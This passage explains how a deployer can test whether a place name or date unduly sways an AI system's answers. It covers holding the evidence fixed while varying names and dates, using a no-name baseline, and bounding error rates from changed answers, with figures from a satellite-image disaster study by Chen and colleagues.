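Any deployer can test whether a place name or date influences a system too much, without access to the model's internals. The deployer keeps the evidence and the question fixed, changes only the place or date, and compares the answers. Chen and colleagues did this with satellite images by changing one opening sentence.

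1. Collect real questions for which the supplied evidence settles the answer, such as whether a clinic's record lists Saturday hours.
2. Ask each question with the true place name, with no name, with the name of an ordinary place and with the name of a famous one. Do the same with dates that should not matter.
3. Repeat some prompts without any change, to measure how often answers vary by chance.
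4. Count how often the answer changes, and record the direction of each change.

The version with no name is essential. The proprietary models in the study gave false alarms 4.6% of the time without a name, 4.0% with the name of another disaster's location, and 9.9% with the name of the true location. Comparing only no name with a wrong name would not have revealed the problem.

The choice of places matters too, because a test with a few obscure towns could easily miss the problem. Across the 43 disasters, the effect of the true name on false alarms ranged from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 28.6 points, for the 2021 earthquake in Haiti.

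Counting only changed answers also understates how much a name influences the model. In nine open-weight models, adding the place and month made "yes" more likely on 80.5% of the images of intact areas photographed after a disaster, but changed the answer from "no" to "yes" on only 22.0%. Where the software reports probabilities, a deployer should compare those as well as the answers.

The results can be compared with the abstention rule without an answer key. If the evidence settles the question, two different answers cannot both be right, so at least one answer in every changed pair is wrong. The average error rate over the two versions is therefore at least half the share of pairs that changed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, about 16.5% of answers changed when the place and month were added, so the error rate was at least 8%. That is too high to use those models alone where c = 99b,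 because at most 1% of answers can be wrong under that threshold. More generally, a system fails the 99% threshold if more than 2% of its answers change, and the 90% threshold if more than 20% do.

A low rate of change does not show that a system is accurate, so the deployer should also include some dates that ought to change the answer. If a record is valid until 31 March, questions about 20 March and 10 April need different replies. For the April question, the system should find a newer record or say that it does not know.
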